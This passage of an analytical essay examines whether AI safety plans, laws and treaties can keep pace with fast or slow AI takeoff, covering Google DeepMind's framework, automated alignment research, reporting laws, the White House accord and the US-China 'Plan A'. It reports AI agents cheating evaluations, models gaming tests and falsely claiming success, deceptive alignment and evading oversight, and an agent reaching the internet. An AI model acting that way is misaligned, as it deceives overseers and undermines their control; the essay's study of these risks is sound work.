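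The framework also ties the compulsory assessment to external release. If Google didn't release its best models during takeoff, it would decide when to run most tests. Google may also choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the critical level. This lets it respond to new evidence, but it fits badly with an anytime approach because some of the work has to start earlier. For example, security level 4 may include better data-centre security and isolated model weights.

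Google has revised the framework three times since 2024. The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, required a review before large-scale internal use of models at the critical levels for AI research. The April 2026 version replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk", so use by even a small group of AI researchers should now trigger a review.

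The same revision introduced a lower threshold for models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that they might significantly undermine human control. Google periodically assesses the risks from such models, including from using them internally. In September, its approach to misalignment had still been exploratory, with no criteria for acceptable risk.

A reviewer at the research organisation GovAI welcomes the earlier threshold in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but finds its definition vague. The reviewer also objects that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens if internal teams disagree. This omission is minor if a decision can take months, but in a five-week takeoff, the model under review might become obsolete before staff agreed on who was in charge.

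### What Google reports about its own pace

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first withheld it from the public, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in AI research as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans were still involved.

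The account changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August, credited recursive self-improvement with much of the lab's recent progress and its faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026). Kavukcuoglu added that people would keep overseeing the process.

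Both accounts may be accurate. AI can speed up coding or the analysis of experiments while a slower step still limits overall progress, and Google's research may also have accelerated after the October report. The number of releases is weak evidence either way, because the models partly serve different purposes. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) describes Carbon as the model for long and difficult reasoning, Hydrogen as the fast one for everyday tasks and Neon as a compromise between ability and cost. But Kavukcuoglu's statement is close to the definition of the acceleration level, and a published measurement of the pace would show how close Google is to it.

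The releases came about 16 days apart on average, so testers who needed four weeks for each would have had to work on several at once. The framework reduces this burden by treating versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Google then has to repeat the full assessment only after a marked gain in capability. This is sensible for small updates, but it relies heavily on the quick checks used to judge whether an update is small.

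### Too little time or the wrong safeguards

In the fast case, the plan would run out of time even if continuity held. Automatic monitoring and limits on access would keep working for a while if Google had already installed them, but three-day steps would be too short for new tests, safety cases and human approvals. Google would also lose a source of warnings that Shah and colleagues value. They expect users to discover abilities that the company missed, but few users would see these models before takeoff was over.

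The assumption that the current paradigm will continue would also be at risk. Shah and colleagues defend it with evidence about the five years to 2030, but at 100 times the 2025 pace, five years of progress takes 18 days. AI researchers could therefore invent a new kind of system during takeoff. The plan fails in the fast case unless Google stops training while the safety work catches up, or AI speeds up every slow part of that work by a similar factor.

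In the slow case, testers have about nine months for each sixfold step. The assumption most likely to fail first is that the current paradigm will continue. One reason the paper gives for this assumption is that companies have little incentive to look for alternatives while the paradigm keeps delivering progress. A takeoff of ten years or more may mean that it is delivering less, which would give companies more reason to look.

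Shah and colleagues describe two ways the assumption could fail. If progress nearly stops, much of their research will lose its relevance, but there will also be less danger. If a new approach replaces the current one, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate". For instance, if a model kept learning after its release, its goals might change, and its original training and tests would then be poor evidence that it was safe. If a dangerous ability came from several easily copied programs working together, restricting access to one of them would achieve little.

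A new paradigm could also interrupt gradual progress. Its abilities might follow a different trend, so developers could no longer use a sixfold increase on the old scale to decide how soon to test. After years of slow progress, capability could jump while the safeguards were still designed for the old kind of system.

In a slow takeoff, Google would at least have time to adapt. It reviews the framework at least once a year, which is often enough if takeoff lasts ten years. Long-term research that the anytime approach leaves out could also produce results, and Shah and colleagues consider such research worth funding. The plan can work in the slow case if Google funds that research early and replaces its safeguards when the technology changes.

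## Using AI to speed up safety research

Google DeepMind and its main competitors expect AI to do much of the safety work once research speeds up. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They think thousands of AI agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

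The plan depends on three claims:

- Models become good enough to help with safety research before they become too dangerous to use.
- People can trust this help or check it.
- The time between those two points is long enough to finish the research.

OpenAI does not take the third claim for granted, writing that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities.

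*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a chain. People first confirm that one generation of AI agents is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Those agents then help gather evidence about the next generation, which does the same for the one after it. People hand over more of the work each time.

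Mistakes add up along such a chain. Suppose takeoff includes 13 generations, one for each sixfold step in effective compute, and each safety assessment has an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong. The chance that at least one is badly wrong is then 49%. With a 1% chance per assessment, it is 12%. A faster takeoff has just as many generations but leaves less time to check each one.

### Hobbhahn's challenge

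In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research asked what researchers should tell a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He wanted companies to publish detailed plans that outsiders could criticise.

Hobbhahn's own answer had two minimum requirements: that the company protect its model weights at level 4 or higher on RAND's scale by the time AI could replace a top researcher, and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research not be scheming successfully. The company would then use this AI to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than one year. He assumed no major breakthrough before that point, so he relied mainly on better versions of existing tools, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

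In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader noted that the plan assumed governments would not act in time, and suggested writing another centred on government oversight. A second reader thought faithful, readable reasoning plus monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first such AI from scheming successfully. That view is harder to defend now that OpenAI reports it can rely less and less on written reasoning.

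Companies have since published much more, including Google DeepMind's 2025 paper and OpenAI's staged reviews. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, is closer to the government-centred plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list and a road map, unlike the group's earlier forecasts. Whether Hobbhahn's hundred years of research can be done in one year still depends on what AI agents can do, and two experiments at Anthropic give some evidence about that.

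### Two experiments with AI researchers

Wen and colleagues studied a stand-in for the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than people. A weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the researcher has to train a stronger model using only those labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of its authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The paper puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

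The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because they could invent new methods and submit results for scoring as often as they liked. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, agents worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no clear gain, and they suspect they applied it badly.

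People still chose the problem, built the tests, blocked some of the cheating and checked the winning methods on new data. They also gave each agent a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents mostly worked on the same few ideas and made slower progress.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults, such as deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

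Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of all attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method, which could raise their score by chance.

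A smaller test in the same paper is closer to what the chain requires, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch index, and the test covered only the ten known faults.

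In both experiments, people had already decided what to measure, and an automated test could score the results. The paper also appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the finding better. The experiments support the first of the three claims for measurable problems but don't show whether it holds for others.

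### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AI to speed up safety research could fail even if no agent is scheming. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in a conversation, and judge what the result implies about the real danger.

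Researchers also have to combine many results that share weaknesses. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can read.

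Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

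Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a benchmark, rather than a person's judgement, to test whether a fix works. Someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Models have done poorly at similar judgements in METR's tests and in *TASTE*, so people would probably have to keep doing this work for now. The second claim therefore also depends on takeoff speed, because people need time to check the benchmark.

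### Why a small amount of slow work matters

If a share f of the research stays at human speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the research takes f + (1 − f)/s of its original time. Suppose a tenth stays at human speed and the rest runs 50 times faster. The total is 0.1 + 0.9/50, or 0.118 of the original time, so the research runs about 8.5 times faster and three years of work takes about four months.

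| Share left at human speed | Speedup of the whole | Time for three years of work | Fits into five weeks (fast case) | Fits into one year (middle case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 times | 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 34 times | Under 5 weeks | Barely | Yes |
| 5% | 14 times | 11 weeks | No | Yes |
| 10% | 8.5 times | 4 months | No | Yes |
| 30% | 3.2 times | 11 months | No | Barely |
| 50% | 2 times | 18 months | No | No |

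Better AI would barely change these results. If a tenth of the work still happened at human speed, even infinitely fast agents would need more than three and a half months. Doing a hundred years of work in one year, Hobbhahn's figure, would require less than 1% of the work to stay at human speed.

Nobody knows what share of the work still needs people, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it is large for AI research in general. OpenAI's research staff now use about three agent workdays for every human workday, yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

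Experiments can also be slow even when no humans are involved. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training to test. They warn that more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so safety research could progress more slowly than capability research.

The feedback loop also speeds up capability research. A one-year takeoff would contain ten years' worth of capability progress and, at the speedup in the example, about eight and a half years' worth of safety research. A five-week takeoff would contain the same capability progress but less than ten months' worth of safety research. Each year gained by pacing would add another eight and a half years' worth of safety research, so the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would be more valuable if this plan works.

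### How much compute to spend, and when

AIs doing safety research need chips that companies also want for capability research and for serving customers. Gan models this tradeoff for a single company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, a regulator can move compute into safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during takeoff.

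In the model, danger rises with capability, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Knowledge gained early therefore protects against more of the danger. Doing this research early also takes less away from customers, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

Giving safety research a constant share of about 15% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 58%. To reach the 51% mentioned earlier without affecting customers more, the company has to use most of the extra safety compute early. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability.

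These results depend heavily on Gan's calibration. He took the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower that risk to 40%. This implies that about eight months of safety research at the original 5% share halves all the remaining danger, an effect nobody has measured. The fall from 25% to 14% in his lower-risk case is not independent support, because he scaled the effect of the pause to match. In both cases, early spending cuts the total hazard by just under half.

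The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff ends. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

The main scenario also leaves out the AI speedup to safety research that the labs are counting on. In it, better AI makes capability research ten times faster during takeoff, but a month of safety research always produces the same amount of knowledge for a given share of compute. Gan calculates that saving compute for later could become the better choice only if safety research became more than about three times as productive during takeoff. The labs hope for much more than that, so they could use his model to justify waiting. This would be risky, because AI help with safety research might arrive too late or be impossible to check.

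### If help comes too late

In the fast case, the plan fails if more than about 1% of the research has to run at human speed. For three years of work, all human judgement and slow experiments would have to fit into 13 days. At the productivity Gan assumes, five weeks of ordinary safety research would remove only about 9% of the remaining danger.

Companies could improve the odds by doing the slow work before takeoff. If people had already finished the slow tenth of the work in the example, agents could do the rest in about 20 days. But some of the slow work, such as long tests of the newest models, cannot start until those models exist. A 60-day waiting period in force before takeoff would help more. It would stretch a five-week takeoff to about five months, just enough for the example's four months of work.

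If takeoff is slow, AI may not help with safety research until late. If poor judgement holds AI back, it will speed up safety research less than capability research, because more of safety research depends on judgement. If chips are the limit, safety researchers will have to compete with every other user for the chips to run capable agents.

In a ten-year takeoff, human researchers could do much of the safety research themselves. Three years of work would take less than a third of that time without any help from AI, and thirty years of work would fit if AI sped up research threefold. Companies would also have time to train more researchers, and later studies could correct earlier mistakes while models were still fairly weak.

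Money and compute are less certain. Anthropic estimated, based on rough labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the amount it pledged would be little more than 1% of its total four years later. The plan can work in a slow takeoff if companies commit a lasting share of their compute to safety and keep hiring people to do the research that AI cannot.

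## Laws, the White House accord and outside evaluators

Companies can drop most of the measures described so far whenever they choose. Laws are harder to drop but take longer to make. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A one-year takeoff that began with the legislature's vote would have ended about half a year before the law applied. Congress may be even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that it can take several years to act.

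A government therefore has to rely mainly on the laws already in force when takeoff begins. Most of these laws require companies to file reports, so their value depends on what starts the filing deadline, how long companies have to file, and what the official who reads the report can do.

### What companies have to report

Three laws set such deadlines for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of it. The third, the EU's AI Act, has a Code of Practice that describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has to show in some other way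 that it complies with the Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Training compute that makes a model subject to the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue above which stricter duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
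| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Deadline for other serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Models used only inside the company | Risk summary every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Risk summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Mostly exempt until release |
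| Who can order a halt | Nobody | Nobody, on safety grounds | European Commission, for models on the market |

The EU's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that companies also have to look for incidents themselves, in media reports, research papers and incident databases.

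In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the first group of these duties by sixteen months, which is longer than the whole takeoff in the middle case. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them in August 2026.

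### Short deadlines for harm, long ones for capability

The 24-hour, 72-hour and 15-day deadlines begin only after a "critical safety incident". California and New York define it in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
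- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last type of incident requires no harm. Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet in September, so California would have required the company to report it only if the agent had used deception and thereby raised catastrophic risk. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights isn't reportable under this definition until someone is injured, whereas the EU Code requires a report within five days, whatever the consequences.

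A bill in Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would close much of this gap. It would count stolen weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would also give companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill.

A dangerous capability is not an incident under any of these definitions. If a model became able to automate AI research, the company could wait to tell California until its next summary of risks from internal use, which has the longest deadline of all. Even then, it would have to report the danger only if it had assessed it by that time. The summary is confidential, so the public and other companies would not see it.

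The next table compares the deadlines with the warning windows at 2, 10 and 50 times the 2025 pace. It assumes that each deadline starts at the first clear sign of danger and that companies use all the time they have.

| Time allowed | Six-month window | Five-week window | One-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (imminent danger) | Almost six months left | Almost five weeks left | Six days left |
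| 72 hours (New York) | Almost six months left | 32 days left | Four days left |
| 15 days (California) | Five and a half months left | 20 days left | Eight days too late |
| Three months (summary of internal use) | Three months left | Up to eight weeks too late | Up to twelve weeks too late |
| One year (making a new rule) | Six months too late | Almost eleven months too late | 51 weeks too late |

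At twice the 2025 pace, even the quarterly summary leaves officials three months to react. At ten times the 2025 pace, whether the summary helps depends on when the sign appears. If it appears at a random point between two summaries, there is a 38% chance that the next one is due within five weeks, and it may come on the last day of that window. With a one-week window, the chance is 8%. California also lets the company choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to any change.

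The difference between 15 days and 72 hours hardly matters now, but at 50 times the 2025 pace it would determine whether a report arrived in time. New York's deadline is also harder to delay because, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting period starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

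A rulemaking that takes a year would finish too late for all three windows. It could still help with a later danger if takeoff is slow enough for one to arise.

### Which duties work without an official

The reporting duties apply automatically. Both state laws also require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and this duty is automatic too. If a company committed in its framework to stop training when a model reached a certain score, the law would require it to stop without any official having to detect anything or sign an order.

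But the company writes the framework and can change it. After a major change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore delete its promise to stop, keep training, and tell the public a month later. If there were only one week of warning, the public would learn of the change three weeks after that week had ended.

Under RAISE, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and three people to contact, so a company with a dangerous model could still meet the requirement. The contacts might save an official some time in an emergency.

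Everything else depends on someone deciding to act. A court can impose a fine only after a state attorney general brings a case. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company in the stricter tier. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public and whether to pass any report on to other agencies.

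Of the three laws, the EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest power. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But this power concerns models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, and those would drive a fast takeoff. None of the three laws lets an official stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

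Officials also depend on the companies for most of what they know. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU Code does better for new releases because it requires independent outside evaluators unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one. It also recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access, which would fit into a five-week window with a week left over.

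Supporters of these laws did not expect reports alone to contain the danger. Amodei says Anthropic backed them in 2025 because the risks were still hard to define, and the evidence from transparency could later help legislators write targeted rules. Starting with transparency made sense if there was time for a second round of laws. He now thinks governments' first steps are at least a year behind AI's progress, and he wants a law that could block dangerous models.

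### The White House accord

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set 90 days. Thirty days would use up most of a five-week window, and the period starts only once a company plans a release.

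The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers more of what happens inside a company. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

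Monitoring during training is a real advance on laws that focus on release. The accord is not law, however, though Trump called it morally binding, and at first it had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to several, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
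| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The process takes 124 days from signature to minimum standards if everyone keeps to the timetable. That would fit into a six-month warning window but is more than three times as long as a five-week one. Four months is quick for six competing companies and a government, and a statute would have taken much longer. Once the controls are running, they can work at whatever speed the company built them for, so the time spent now may matter more than any later deadline.

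The audit is the weak point because, as Stan notes, no date is set for the auditors to finish. If an auditor hired on 31 December needed twelve weeks, as METR did for its study of Anthropic, its findings would arrive in late March. One of the AI Futures Project's estimates puts full automation of AI research before that, in February. The committee's meeting is also only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If an auditor finds that the controls do not work, the company still decides what to do.

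### Evaluators who already have a desk

Outside evaluators spend much of their time negotiating access, learning the company's systems and finding out which data exist before they can examine anything. Embedded evaluators do this once. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

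Evaluators with this access can notice a worrying result at about the same time as the company's own staff, without waiting for a release, an incident report or the end of a quarter. This could cut the time to detection from weeks to days. The gain is smaller for gradual changes, such as the acceleration of research, which show up only over several models.

What the public learns from outside evaluators depends on their contracts with the companies. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A two-week delay would be harmless today, but it would use up almost half of a five-week window and all of a one-week window.

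Redactions can be a bigger problem than delays. Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's study of its research speed, so officials could read the conclusion but could not check much of the evidence.

Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power. A bank examiner's agency can order the bank to stop, whereas METR can only report its findings to the company and, within limits, to the public. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after staff knew about the problem, so faster detection would have helped little.

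Contracts could give evaluators a way to alert the government immediately. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), already links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence. But an evaluator who used it might breach a confidentiality agreement. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to employees who work on risk, and probably don't cover an outside evaluator with an employee's access. Cal OES also couldn't order a halt after receiving the report.

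### Laws in a short takeoff and a long one

The laws fail in the fast case. At 100 times the 2025 pace, a 24-hour deadline allows more than three months' worth of progress before anyone outside the company has to know, and a 15-day deadline allows about four years' worth. The whole takeoff could fall between two quarterly summaries. Embedded evaluators might still see the danger in time, but they would have to persuade the company's management within days, while its competitors carried on. Controls that companies have already installed under the accord are most likely to work, along with any automatic halt in their own frameworks. To do better, legislators would have to act before takeoff, by passing a rule that covers internal use and stops development by default.

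In the slow case, the same laws could work fairly well, although their thresholds would become outdated. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model after ten years with less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model. A company that worked on superintelligence without selling anything could stay below the revenue threshold for the decade. Companies would learn what the evaluators test for, and an auditor who had depended on the same client for years might become reluctant to fail it.

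In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to correct most of this. From 2028, New York's office must report to the governor and legislature every year, and it can recommend changes to the law in its report. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report annually on whether auditors remain independent. Courts could settle what counts as an incident, and after 40 quarterly summaries from each company, officials would be much better at spotting a weak one. The main danger is that politicians weaken or postpone the rules during the quiet years. The EU has already postponed some of its rules, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace separate state laws, which could be stricter or looser than New York's. If the rules survive, public regulation has its best chance of working in a slow takeoff, but governments would still need to add the power to stop a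 model that a company uses only internally.

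## International agreements and threats of sabotage

National laws don't stop foreign competitors from developing AI. If the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If the US and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Some researchers have proposed treaties to slow or stop AI development worldwide. Others want states to deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage.

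The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario. Most of it describes Plan A, the deal between the US and China that the group recommends, but it also sketches four alternatives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes all five:

| Plan | What the US does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down |
| B | Sabotages other countries' AI projects to gain time |
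| C | Uses up its lead to be somewhat more careful |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Joins a worldwide shutdown of AI development |

The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

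### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the authors, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Plan A would therefore turn a middle-case takeoff into a slow one.

In the scenario, the US and China reach a deal in 2029, and AI development stops for about six months. From about 2030, companies may keep adding chips, but they have to publish their research, and an international consortium decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of models at that level then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and the pause can continue until the problem is solved.

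The US and China do not trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, and inspectors at the factories would make sure every new chip goes to a licensed data centre. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records and look for the large data centres that hold most of them. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects to find 98.5% of the chips this way. Each country would then move its chips to sites the other can inspect.

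Kokotajlo also wants research data centres to publish logs of their work in real time, so that rival companies, academics and foreign governments can look for violations. He considers monthly inspections too weak, because a company could do forbidden work between visits. At ten times the 2025 pace, a company could make ten months' worth of progress between one monthly inspection and the next.

If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the data centres built since the deal began. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction and provides two ways to do it. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The US would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that either could seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo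 hopes this would carry less risk of a world war than missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

The deal has to be ready before takeoff begins, and the schedule is already tight. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology needs one to two years of preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that it will take a few years, even with serious effort. The design in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is still a working draft, with a request for specialists to point out mistakes. Two years of work starting in December 2026 would end in December 2028. In July, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by then, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier.

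Some preparation does not require a treaty. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government and industry build test sites for verification hardware and one fully verifiable data centre. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with domestic limits on US companies, partly because a breakthrough could come while diplomats were still negotiating.

A deal also has to last. The START and New START nuclear treaties between the US and Russia held for decades before collapsing, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is meant to give everyone a reason to stay. China gets near-parity in a race it is losing, and Americans get a share of very rapid economic growth, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. Reliable lie detectors would also make agreements more stable because, in a line *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, anyone who refused a test would need an excuse. The scenario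 doesn't have them until 2037, so the deal would have to survive its first seven or eight years without them.

### How stored-up chips shorten takeoff

Plan A includes the threat of destruction because the deal would make any later race much faster. Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

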